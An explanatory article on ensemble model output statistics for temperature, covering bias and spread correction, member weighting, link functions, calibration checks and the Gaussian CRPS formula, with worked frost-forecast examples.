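# Ensemble model output statistics for temperature: fitting a Gaussian forecast to the ensemble mean and spread

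## Ensemble forecasts, their errors and the correction model

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a statistical method that turns a set of weather forecasts for the same place and time into a probability distribution. For temperature, this is a Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Its centre depends on the average of the forecasts, and its width depends on how much they differ. Four coefficients define these relationships, and a forecaster estimates them from past forecasts and the temperatures that followed. The method dates from 2003 to 2005, and several weather services now use it operationally, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026).

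A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and that estimate always contains errors. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small differences at the start can grow into large ones after some days. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with small changes to the model itself. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensembles in 1992, thirteen years after it began issuing forecasts with no estimate of uncertainty. According to its *Fact sheet*, the ensemble has 51 members: a control run that uses the best available data and an unaltered model, and 50 runs with slight perturbations.

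The ensemble mean (the average of the members) and the ensemble spread *s* (their standard deviation) summarise an ensemble of temperatures. Forecasters use the spread as a guide to confidence. The UK's Met Office explains in *What is an ensemble forecast?* that the weather is very uncertain if the members differ a lot, and that forecasters can trust the members more if they are much alike.

An ensemble of 50 temperatures is not yet a probability distribution. Counting members gives a rough probability, so that 10 out of 50 below freezing would mean a 20% chance of frost, but it works poorly for rare events because ensembles are small. If the true chance of frost were 0.6%, about three in four 50-member ensembles would have no member below freezing, and counting would put the chance at zero. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output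 Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), give a typical size of 5 to 50 members and conclude that the output needs some further processing before it amounts to a distribution.

A larger ensemble would ease that problem, but counting members also relies on a more basic assumption, that the temperature that will occur is one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Bröcker and Smith (2008), in *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, argue that few if any real ensembles satisfy this assumption. They propose treating the ensemble as a source of information about the coming temperature and using a statistical model to translate that information into probabilities. EMOS is one such model, and it is needed because raw ensembles (ensembles before any statistical correction) commonly show two faults at weather stations.

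### Bias and underdispersion

Bias is the tendency of forecasts for a station to be too warm or too cold on average. Terrain is a common cause, because a weather model works with average conditions over grid boxes several kilometres wide, and its land surface is smoother than the real one. According to ECMWF's user guide, the model's terrain can lower mountain peaks and omit narrow valleys. In the guide's example, the Swiss town of Vevey, on Lake Geneva, is at 412 m, but the relevant grid point is at 693 m. Stations are generally slightly below the model's surface because they are more likely to be in valleys (ECMWF, *Assimilation of 2m temperature*).

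ECMWF's forecast charts for named places adjust for the difference in height by assuming that air warms by 5.5 °C per kilometre of descent. For Vevey this adds about 1.5 °C. The adjustment fails during a temperature inversion, when cold air lies beneath warmer air. On a clear, still night a valley floor can be colder than the slopes above it, so adding 1.5 °C moves the forecast the wrong way. Coasts also cause errors. The seaside town of Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, shares a grid point with inland Newport, and the model treats that point as entirely land. A fixed physical rule cannot correct for all these local effects, but past errors at the station show their combined result.

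An ensemble is underdispersed when its spread is too small for the errors that occur. One check is how often the range of the members contains the observed temperature. If the observation behaved like one more member alongside 50 others, it would be equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking and would fall outside the range in 2 cases out of 51. The range should therefore contain about 96% of observations. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, tested two-day ECMWF forecasts at 69 German stations over ten months of 2016 and found that the range contained 58% of observations. The raw range averaged 3.0 °C in width. EMOS with separate coefficients for each station widened the interval to 6.8 °C, which contained 97% of observations.

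Some of those misses must come from bias, since an ensemble centred on the wrong temperature will miss even if its width is right. But removing bias does not widen the ensemble, and in the 2005 paper's temperature test it barely raised the share of observations inside the range. Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003), in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, measured the shortfall in spread at London's Heathrow airport, using ECMWF forecasts for every day of 2002. The shortfall varied with lead time, the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it is for. To match the errors, the spread had to be multiplied by about 4 at the start of the forecast, about 2 one day ahead, and about 1.2 at longer lead times.

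They suggest two reasons. The first is that the members share the faults of the model that produced them, so the differences between them do not show those faults. The second is that the model predicts the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, while a thermometer also responds to small-scale variations around the station that no member includes. Wilks and Hamill, in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts* (2007), add a third reason, which is that the methods for choosing the starting conditions are imperfect. ECMWF now runs a second ensemble from a machine-learned model instead of a physics-based one, but Lakatos reports that both systems often show systematic errors, so the need for correction remains.

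### From a fixed uncertainty to one that varies

Forecasters corrected bias long before ensembles existed. Model output statistics (MOS), in use since the early 1970s, is in its simplest form a regression of observed temperatures on forecast ones. The forecaster collects past pairs of forecast and observation, fits a straight line to them, and reads tomorrow's corrected forecast off the line. The scatter of past observations around the line gives an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. Applied to the ensemble mean, the procedure yields a full probability forecast, a Gaussian centred on the corrected forecast with a standard deviation equal to the typical size of that scatter.

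This is already a respectable forecast. Jewson (2004), summarizing his group's experiments in *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, argues that it should be the baseline for anything more elaborate. It corrects the bias, and its uncertainty is right on average even where the ensemble spread is far too small. But its uncertainty is the same every day. A settled week under high pressure gets the same standard deviation as a week when a front might arrive, although the ensemble spread may have differed clearly between the two.

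Gneiting and colleagues compared the ensemble variance (the square of the spread) with the squared error of the ensemble mean in forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America from January to June 2000. The correlation was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region. During one 40-day stretch it was only 0.11. The spread therefore gives some information about the error, but how much varies from one period to another, so a correction method must be able to use the spread when it is informative and ignore it when it is not.

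EMOS does this by keeping the regression line for the mean and adding a second line for the standard deviation. The temperature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where

μ = a + b × (ensemble mean)

σ = c + d × s

The coefficients a and b correct the location of the forecast. The offset a shifts every forecast by the same amount, and the slope b scales the day-to-day variations of the ensemble mean. At Heathrow the best value of b was slightly below 1 at all lead times, so the ensemble mean varied too much around the seasonal normal. When temperatures are in plain degrees Celsius, the bias correction depends on both coefficients. With a = −0.6 and b = 0.95, the correction lowers a forecast of 2 °C by 0.7 °C and a forecast of 20 °C by 1.6 °C.

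The coefficients c and d correct the width. The offset c is the uncertainty that would remain even if all members agreed exactly, so it covers sources of error that the ensemble does not sample. The slope d sets how much σ changes with the spread. If the spread contains no useful information, the fit gives a d close to zero, c increases to compensate, and the model reduces to ordinary regression with a constant uncertainty. Setting c = 0 and d = 1 would use the ensemble spread as σ without correction.

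Jewson tried correcting the ensemble spread at Heathrow by multiplying it by a single coefficient, and got worse forecasts than regression with constant uncertainty gave. The uncorrected spread did worse still, and at short lead times it did worse than the climatological distribution. The multiplier performed poorly because it had to exceed 1 to raise the average uncertainty to a realistic level, which also magnified day-to-day changes in spread that were already too large. An offset and a slope together can raise the average uncertainty while damping its variation.

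At Heathrow, the correction strongly damped the variation in uncertainty. The raw ensemble implied that uncertainty varied by 20% to 55% of its average level, compared with 5% to 20% after correction. The model with both coefficients was the first in Jewson's series to beat ordinary regression, but the improvement was too small to be significant on data outside the fitting sample. These results cover one station and one year of forecasts, so they are weak evidence about the value of spread elsewhere. They do give good reason to fit c and d from data rather than assume that a small ensemble spread means low uncertainty.

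### A frost forecast, before and after

Suppose tonight's ensemble for a valley station has a mean of 2.0 °C and a spread of 0.8 °C, and past forecasts at the station gave the coefficients a = −0.6, b = 0.95, c = 1.0 and d = 0.5. A grower wants to know the chance that the temperature will fall below 0 °C.

A Gaussian with the raw mean and spread puts freezing 2.0 / 0.8 = 2.5 standard deviations below the centre, and a normal distribution has only 0.6% of its probability that far down. With the correction,

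μ = −0.6 + 0.95 × 2.0 = 1.3 °C

σ = 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 °C

Freezing is now 1.3 / 1.4 = 0.93 standard deviations below the centre, so the probability of frost is about 18%, up from about 0.6% (one night in 160) before the correction. Applying each half of the correction separately shows where the increase comes from.

| Correction applied | Mean (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Probability of frost |
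|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Mean only | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Spread only | 2.0 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Both | 1.3 | 1.4 | 18% |

Correcting only the bias or only the spread would not have been enough. If the fitted model is right, removing the bias but keeping the raw spread would still understate the risk of frost by a factor of more than three. The coefficients also determine how the forecast responds on other nights. With the same ensemble mean but a spread of 2.0 °C, σ would have risen to 2.0 °C and the chance of frost to 26%.

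### Calibration and sharpness

Judging a probability forecast takes many cases, because either outcome on a single night is consistent with an 18% chance of frost. A forecasting method is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, frost should occur on about 18% of all the nights given an 18% chance. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the observations. A narrow distribution is more useful to the grower than a wide one if its probabilities can be trusted.

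The usual check on calibration uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. For each past case, the PIT value is the probability that the forecast assigned to the observed temperature or anything lower. If the valley station recorded −0.5 °C, the PIT value under the corrected forecast would be 0.10, which is unremarkable. Under the raw Gaussian it would be 0.001, and a value that low should occur only about once in a thousand nights.

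If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. The shape of an uneven histogram helps to diagnose the fault. Forecast distributions that are too narrow leave too many observations in their tails and produce a U shape, while distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. Forecasts that are too warm concentrate the values near 0. The equivalent tool for a raw ensemble is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls at each rank among the members.

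However, a flat histogram does not guarantee a good forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) demonstrate this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the simulation draws a random state of the atmosphere and then an observation scattered around it with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knows the state and issues the distribution from which the observation is drawn. A climatological forecaster ignores the state and issues the same long-run distribution every time, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Both get flat histograms. A third forecaster switches at random between three faulty forecasts, one biased upwards, one biased downwards and one too wide, and gets a nearly flat histogram because the errors cancel when the cases are pooled.

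They propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the method with the narrowest distributions from among those whose probabilities match observed frequencies. This criterion rules out the raw ensemble, which is sharp but badly calibrated, and ranks the climatological forecaster below the ideal one. Most EMOS users fit the coefficients by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which combines calibration and sharpness in a single number.

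### Origin and names

Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann developed the method while working in London for Risk Management Solutions, a risk-modelling company. They wanted forecasts for pricing weather derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on the recorded weather. Pricing a weather option requires the whole distribution of future temperatures, while a simple swap requires only the mean. Their preprint appeared in 2003 and the journal version in 2004. The method makes σ a linear function of s, as in the equations above, and chooses the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the past observations most probable. Jewson called it spread regression.

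Gneiting, Raftery, Westveld and Goldman, at the University of Washington, published their version in 2005 under the name ensemble model output statistics. They made the variance σ² a linear function of s², which Jewson and colleagues had mentioned as an alternative in a footnote, and they introduced minimum CRPS estimation for the coefficients. Their ensemble had five members, each driven by data from a different source, so they gave each member its own weight in the mean. For ensembles whose members are interchangeable, like the perturbed runs at ECMWF, they recommended using the ensemble mean alone. They also tested their forecasts on data outside the fitting period, and pointed out that the earlier paper had not.

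A third name, nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, appears in Wilks and Hamill's 2007 comparison. "Nonhomogeneous" means that the error variance can differ from case to case, whereas ordinary regression assumes it is constant. Bröcker and Smith compared the two original versions and identified their common insight as choosing the coefficients by the quality of the resulting forecasts rather than by how well the Gaussian describes the ensemble members.

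According to Lakatos, the most popular form of EMOS for temperature today is a Gaussian with linear equations for the mean and standard deviation. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies Gaussian EMOS at each site and lead time to the Met Office's physics-based ensemble and, separately, to an AI ensemble from ECMWF.

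## Choosing the equations for the mean and the spread

The equations above predict μ from the ensemble mean and make σ a linear function of the spread *s*. A forecaster can also give each member its own weight in the equation for μ, or make σ a nonlinear function of *s*. The right equation for μ depends on where the members come from, and a poor choice makes the forecasts measurably worse. The form of the equation for σ has mattered much less in tests. At one well-studied station, whether that equation included the spread at all also mattered much less than the choice of equation for μ.

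### One slope, or a weight for each member

In its general form the equation for the mean is

μ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₘXₘ

where X₁ to Xₘ are the forecasts of the *m* members. The members do not need separate offsets. If one of them always runs 2 °C too warm, it adds the same amount to the sum every day, and a absorbs it.

Separate weights make sense if each member keeps its identity from one day to the next. In the University of Washington ensemble that Gneiting and colleagues used, all five members came from the same regional model, but each started from a different analysis (an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere). Three came from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), one from the Canadian Meteorological Centre and one from the US Navy. A member that has done well for a month will probably do well tomorrow, so its record is useful for setting its weight.

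The perturbed runs of the ECMWF ensemble have no such identity. Member 17 today shares only its number with member 17 tomorrow, so any difference between the fitted weights of members 17 and 18 would be noise. The noise would also be large, because 40 days of training data from a single station are too few to estimate 50 weights. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) therefore sets all the weights equal for this ensemble. The weighted sum then reduces to b times the ensemble mean, where b is *m* times the common weight.

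Some ensembles fall between these cases because their members are interchangeable only within groups, and the members of each group share a weight. In *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods for temperature and wind*, Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013) used a Hungarian ensemble of one control run and ten perturbed runs. They gave the control its own weight and the perturbed runs a shared one. They also tried three groups, because the ten perturbed runs come from only five disturbances, each added to the control's starting conditions for one run and subtracted for another. The control, the runs with added disturbances and the runs with subtracted disturbances then had separate weights.

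Using the ensemble mean worsens the forecast when the members are distinguishable. When Gneiting and colleagues forced their five weights to be equal, the scores became up to 7% worse. Equal weighting gives the three NCEP-based members 60% of the total weight, although their forecasts were much alike. The 7% figure comes from a 39-day test on one small ensemble, so it is only a rough guide to the loss elsewhere.

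### Why correlated members get negative weights

A member's weight depends on its own accuracy and on what it adds to the others. Suppose members A and B are both more accurate than C, but A and B nearly always agree while C is independent of them. Once A is in the equation, B adds little, and C can be more useful than B despite its larger errors.

Strong correlation between forecast errors can make a weight negative. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have typical errors of 2.0 °C and 2.5 °C, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. If the weights must add up to 1, the combination with the smallest mean squared error gives the better forecast a weight of 1.4 and the worse one −0.4. This is because the worse forecast tends to err in the same direction as the better one, but by more. When the worse forecast is the warmer of the two, the better one is probably too warm as well, so the best estimate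 is colder than both. For any such pair, the worse forecast's weight is negative if the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.8 here.

The negative weight lowers the typical error only from 2.0 °C to 1.95 °C. It is also sensitive to the correlation, and would be +0.09 if the correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.9. A few weeks of data are not enough to estimate the correlation precisely, so fitted weights for similar members can change sharply from one training window to the next. Negative weights are also hard to explain, since they lower the forecast when the member's own forecast rises. Gneiting and colleagues suggest that they could be viewed as an artefact, and propose a variant called EMOS+ that removes them.

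EMOS+ starts with an ordinary fit. If any weights are negative, the forecaster sets them to zero, recomputes the ensemble spread from the remaining members, and fits the other coefficients again, repeating these steps until no weight is negative. The paper's example uses the variance link, σ² = c + d s², for a two-day forecast of sea-level pressure, in millibars, for Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000.

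| Fit | NCEP Aviation | Canadian | NCEP Eta | NCEP NGM | US Navy | a | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 135.61 | 5.74 | 0.00 |
| Without Eta | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 143.23 | 5.81 | 0.00 |
| Without Eta and NGM (final) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 130.34 | 5.88 | 0.00 |

During the training window, the three NCEP-based members had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with one another. The first fit gave most of their combined weight to the most accurate of them and a negative weight to the Eta-based one. Dropping the Eta-based member changed the NGM-based member's weight from 0.01 to −0.09, which is why the procedure has to repeat. The final equation keeps one NCEP-based member, with 36% of the total weight. The offset *a* is large because the weights add up to 0.87 and it supplies the remaining 13% of a pressure near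 1,000 millibars, so its size doesn't indicate a large bias.

Removing members did not reduce accuracy. Over the test period, the mean CRPS for pressure was 1.393 with unrestricted weights and 1.389 with EMOS+. For temperature it was 1.606 with both. The procedure also identifies members that an ensemble could do without. The NGM-based member had a weight of zero throughout the test for both variables, and the university dropped it from the ensemble on 1 August 2000, shortly after the test ended.

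EMOS+ also changed the equation for the spread. In the pressure forecasts, d was close to zero on most days with unrestricted weights but mostly above zero with EMOS+, which calculates the spread from fewer, less similar members. Gneiting and colleagues infer that near-duplicate members can hide a relationship between spread and error.

Baran and colleagues require non-negative weights within the fit itself instead of using EMOS+. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) sets out the model with weights of either sign and describes EMOS+ as an alternative. The scores hardly differ, so the main reasons to prefer non-negative weights are that they are easier to interpret and can show which members are redundant.

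### Three links between spread and uncertainty

The equation for σ has three common forms:

- the standard-deviation link, σ = c + d s
- the variance link, σ² = c + d s²
- the log link, log σ = c + d log s, which is the same as σ = eᶜ sᵈ

The letters c and d stand for different quantities in each link, so a value from one link cannot be used in another. We can compare the links' shapes using the valley station from the frost example, where c = 1.0 and d = 0.5 with the standard-deviation link. At a spread of 1 °C, σ is then 1.5 °C and rises by 0.5 °C per degree of spread. The variance link has the same value and slope there if c = 1.5 and d = 0.75, as does the log link if c = 0.41 and d = 0.33, but the three links give different values of σ at other spreads.

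| Link | σ as s approaches 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Variance | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 2.87 |
| Log | 0 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 2.16 |

The choice of link makes only a modest difference at ordinary spreads. With μ = 1.3 °C and a spread of 3 °C, the chance of frost would be 30% with the standard-deviation link, 33% with the variance link and 27% with the log link. The probabilities differ much more when the ensemble members almost coincide. At a spread of 0.1 °C, they would be 11%, 14% and 3%.

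As the spread approaches zero, σ falls linearly to c with the standard-deviation link. With the variance link, it levels off at the square root of c, so changes in a very small spread have almost no effect. Both links therefore keep a minimum uncertainty, which suits an ensemble that omits some sources of error. The log link has no minimum. If d is positive, σ shrinks to zero with the spread, so the forecast becomes certain when the members agree, even by chance.

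This matters most for small ensembles, where members can agree by chance. If the members are random draws from a Gaussian, the spread of five members will be less than half the true spread about 9% of the time. With 50 members, this almost never happens.

The log link keeps σ positive whatever the coefficients are. The standard-deviation and variance links need both coefficients to be non-negative and at least one to be positive, which keeps σ positive whenever the spread is positive. Without these limits, fitting a standard-deviation link could produce a negative c that causes no trouble in the training data but gives a negative σ on the first day with an unusually small spread. Gneiting and colleagues keep d non-negative by writing it as a square, and Siegert, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial forecast postprocessing*, write both terms as exponentials, σ² = e^γ + e^δ s². These parameterizations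 also affect how easily a numerical fit converges.

With the log link, d can be negative, which would make the forecast distribution narrower as the members move apart. The link also can't be used when every member gives the same temperature, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

*D-Vine GAM Copula based Quantile Regression with Application to Ensemble Postprocessing* (2023) uses the log link for temperature, with separate coefficients for each station. Its seasonal version adds annual cycles to both equations and makes log σ depend on *s* instead of log *s*. This change restores a minimum uncertainty and keeps σ positive, but makes σ grow exponentially with the spread. When matched to the table at a spread of 1 °C, this form gives a minimum σ of 1.07 °C and stays close to the variance link up to a spread of 3 °C. At a spread of 5 °C, it gives a σ of 5.7 °C, compared with 3.5 °C for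 the standard-deviation link.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-Tuning Nonhomogeneous Regression for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts*, directly compared all three links for rainfall, using ECMWF forecasts at ten stations in the Alps. For 24-hour totals with a Gaussian cut off at zero, the median CRPS was 1.192 with the log link, 1.197 with the standard-deviation link and 1.209 with the variance link, a range of 1.4%. The range shrank to 0.2% with a distribution that allows more extreme values, so part of the log link's apparent advantage came from using the wrong distribution. The fitted curves differed most at small spreads, as in the table above, but for rainfall the log link gave the largest uncertainty there. Rainfall errors behave differently from temperature errors, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives no reason to expect large gains from changing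 the link.

### What c and d mean

The two coefficients are easiest to understand if we sort past nights by spread. Suppose a station has only two kinds of night, with spreads of 0.5 °C and 2.0 °C, and the forecaster knows the typical error of the corrected mean for each. If we plot typical error against spread, the standard-deviation link is the straight line through the two points.

| Typical error at s = 0.5 (°C) | Typical error at s = 2.0 (°C) | c | d |
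|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

In the first row, the spread needs no correction. In the third, the errors are nearly the same on both kinds of night, so d is small and c is large. Such a pair of values means that the spread is only weakly related to the day's error. In the last row, spread and error are unrelated, so the line is flat and d is zero, much as in the Hope Airport fit. If errors were larger on nights of small spread, the line would slope downwards, but the limit on d would keep d at zero.

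The offset can vary by location. Siegert and colleagues fitted the variance link to ECMWF temperature forecasts across Europe and smoothed the coefficients between neighbouring grid points. The offset was systematically above 1 over land and below 1 over the sea at all lead times, so the ensemble was more underdispersed over land.

A small d is harder to interpret. The true uncertainty may hardly change from day to day, or it may change without the ensemble tracking it. Sampling noise also lowers d, because the fit gives less weight to the spread when some of its variation is random. Even if the true uncertainty never changed, the spread of a five-member ensemble would vary by about 36% of its average by chance, and that of a 51-member ensemble by about 10%.

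The values of c and d cannot be compared directly, because c is in degrees and d multiplies a spread. Jewson and colleagues instead express the day-to-day variation in σ as a fraction of its average:

d × (standard deviation of s over time) / (c + d × average s)

If the spread at the valley station averages 1.2 °C and varies by 0.4 °C, its variation is 33% of the average. Correction with c = 1.0 and d = 0.5 raises the average to 1.6 °C and reduces the variation to 0.2 °C, which is 12.5% of the new average.

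This fraction is a better guide to the value of the spread than the correlation between spread and error, which meteorologists often quote. Jewson, in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, points out that adding an offset to the spread, however large, does not change its correlation with the size of the error. The correlation can therefore be high even when the corrected uncertainty stays close to its average, and a constant σ would then do just as well.

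Even knowing the true σ every night hardly improves the mean CRPS unless σ varies a great deal. Suppose σ is 0.8 °C on half of all nights and 1.2 °C on the other half, a variation of 20% around the mean. A forecaster who always knows which kind of night is coming will have a mean CRPS of 0.564 °C. One who issues a σ of 1.0 °C every night will have 0.570 °C, only 1% worse. The loss grows roughly with the square of the variation, so it would be less than 0.1% for a variation of 5% and about 8% for one of 55%.

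The average can hide differences that matter to some users. When μ is two degrees above freezing, the chance of frost is 0.6% on the quieter nights in this example and 4.8% on the other nights. The constant forecast gives 2.3% on both.

### The tests at Heathrow

The corrected uncertainty at Heathrow varied by 5% to 20% of its average, so on this reasoning the spread should have helped little there. Jewson, in *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, tested this by fitting the coefficients on one half of 2002 and forecasting the other half, then swapping the halves. Both times, the model that used the spread was almost indistinguishable from the regression with constant uncertainty. Yet when fitted to the whole year, d had been significantly above zero at every lead time. The spread contained information about the error, but too little to improve the forecasts. Jewson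 also notes that the variation left after correction was barely more than an ensemble of that size would show by chance.

A poor choice of link could have caused this, since no theory requires σ to be a linear function of *s*. Jewson therefore compared four links on the same data: the standard-deviation link, the variance link, one that made 1/σ a linear function of 1/*s*, and one that made 1/σ² a linear function of 1/*s*². With the last two, σ levels off at large spreads instead of small ones. The comparison did not include the log link. All the coefficients could vary with the season.

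The four links produced visibly different values of σ from day to day, but almost the same likelihood for the past observations. Each did slightly better than a constant σ, but letting the bias correction vary with the season had helped much more.

Jewson concluded that the variations in spread contain little information, and advised forecasters to keep σ constant until someone showed otherwise. He also acknowledged that all four links might describe the real relationship equally poorly. Either explanation could account for the near-tie, so it does not show that the links are equivalent in general.

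The evidence is narrow. It comes from a single station and year and an ensemble more than two decades old, and the out-of-sample test had only six months of training data. The coefficients from the two halves of the year differed by more than sampling error seemed to account for, perhaps because ECMWF changed its system during 2002. Jewson also removed seasonal changes in the mean and variability of temperature before fitting, which left less variation in uncertainty for the spread to explain. Likelihood over the whole distribution depends mainly on ordinary days, and he suggests that the spread might be more valuable under a score that concentrates on the tails.

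### Evidence from other ensembles

The Pacific Northwest test supports the same conclusion as the Heathrow test, although it was not designed to measure the value of the spread. For pressure, EMOS had a 16% lower CRPS than the bias-corrected ensemble, even though d was negligible on most days. Nearly all of that gain must have come from the weights and from a realistic average uncertainty. EMOS+ made much more use of the spread and scored no better. But the test used only five ensemble members and 39 days, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the spread.

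Later work on temperature gives less direct evidence. Siegert and colleagues fitted both constant-uncertainty regression and EMOS at each grid point, using only 20 past forecasts, but did not compare their scores. Their results show how noisy the spread coefficients can be. Smoothing the coefficients across the map improved the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observation, by 0.004 to 0.02 for regression and by 0.09 to 0.15 for EMOS. Before smoothing, the EMOS distributions were too narrow on average. With so few cases, estimating a separate d at each location can easily add more error than using the spread removes.

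*Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting with a Heteroscedastic Autoregressive Ensemble Postprocessing model* (2019) uses far more data, with about 4,340 forecast dates at each of 76 stations. Its model estimates part of the uncertainty from the sequence of past forecast errors and adds the ensemble spread. It beat EMOS significantly for forecasts two and three days ahead, which suggests that recent errors contain information about uncertainty that the spread misses. The margin does not measure what the spread contributes, because the model differs from EMOS in how it treats past errors as well as in how it uses the spread.

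These results do not establish whether the spread term improves temperature forecasts from a modern ensemble. The term adds little computation, so it is sensible to include it and compare the result with a constant σ on data outside the training window.

### Which equations to use

For an ensemble of interchangeable members, such as the perturbed runs at ECMWF, a good choice is a single slope on the ensemble mean and the standard-deviation link with c and d at zero or above. The variance link is equally good. If the software cannot impose limits on the coefficients, the log link is reasonable for a large ensemble whose spread never comes close to zero.

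When an ensemble has a few distinguishable members from different models or analyses, each should have its own non-negative weight, and the spread should be calculated only from members with positive weights. Correcting each member's bias before calculating the spread is also worthwhile, because differences in bias widen the spread every day, regardless of that day's uncertainty. In the Pacific Northwest pressure forecasts, correcting the members separately reduced the average range of the ensemble from 3.9 to 2.8 millibars. The log link is best avoided here because a few members can agree by chance.

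If an ensemble combines several groups of interchangeable members, the members of each group should share one weight. A control run can have its own weight, but with 50 perturbed members beside it, the plain ensemble mean is a simpler starting point. For any ensemble with only a few weeks of past forecasts from a single station, d should be set to zero and σ estimated as a constant until there are enough data to show that the spread helps.

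## Fitting the coefficients by minimising the CRPS

Minimum CRPS estimation chooses the coefficients a, b, c and d in the equations for μ and σ that give the lowest average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over the training data. Any set of coefficients gives a Gaussian forecast for each night in those data, and the CRPS measures how well that forecast matched the temperature that followed, with lower scores for better matches. For a Gaussian, the score and its gradient both have short formulas. With the standard-deviation link, σ = c + d s, the average score is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

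### Two forms of the score

The CRPS measures the gap between two curves. The first is the forecast's cumulative distribution F, where F(t) is the probability of a temperature of t or lower. The second is a step that rises from 0 to 1 at the observed temperature y. The score squares the gap at each temperature and integrates over all temperatures:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ y} equals 1 if t is at or above y, and 0 if it is below.

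At a single temperature, the squared gap is the Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose again that the valley station recorded −0.5 °C, so frost occurred. The corrected forecast gave frost a probability of 18%, so its squared gap at 0 °C is about 0.7. The Gaussian with the raw mean and spread gave it 0.6%, so its squared gap is almost 1. The CRPS integrates the squared gap over all temperatures, so it does not depend on a choice of threshold such as 0 °C, and it is measured in degrees.

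Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a second form, which holds for any forecast distribution with a finite mean:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the observation. The second is half the average distance between two draws, so a wide forecast has more subtracted from its score than a narrow one.

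The two forms agree because the distance between two temperatures is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. An expected distance is therefore the integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that t separates the two temperatures. If t is below y, it separates a draw from the observation with probability F(t), and it separates two independent draws with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)). Subtracting half of the second probability from the first leaves F(t)², the squared gap at t. If t is at or above y, the same calculation gives (1 − F(t))².

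If the forecast is a single temperature, every draw from it is the same and the score reduces to the absolute error, so probability forecasts and single-temperature forecasts can be compared on the same scale. A single-temperature forecast of 1.3 °C would have scored 1.8 that night.

### The formula for a Gaussian

For a Gaussian forecast, each draw is X = μ + σZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution. Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the standardised error, φ the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Then E|X − y| = σ E|Z − z|, and splitting the average at z gives two integrals:

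- below z, ∫ (z − t) φ(t) dt = zΦ(z) + φ(z)
- above z, ∫ (t − z) φ(t) dt = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))

Both follow from the fact that −φ(t) is an antiderivative of t φ(t). Their sum is z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z).

The difference X − X′ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2. The average size of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so E|X − X′| = 2σ/√π. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) lists both expectations. Putting them together,

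CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Gneiting and colleagues derived the same formula from the integral by repeated integration by parts. Gneiting and Raftery write that the lack of such formulas had limited use of the CRPS, and that earlier authors had proposed numerical integration instead.

For an observation of −0.5 °C, the two forecasts for the valley station score as follows.

| Forecast | μ | σ | z | E\|X − y\| | ½ E\|X − X′\| | CRPS |
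|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean and spread | 2.0 | 0.8 | −3.13 | 2.50 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| Corrected | 1.3 | 1.4 | −1.29 | 1.93 | 0.79 | 1.14 |

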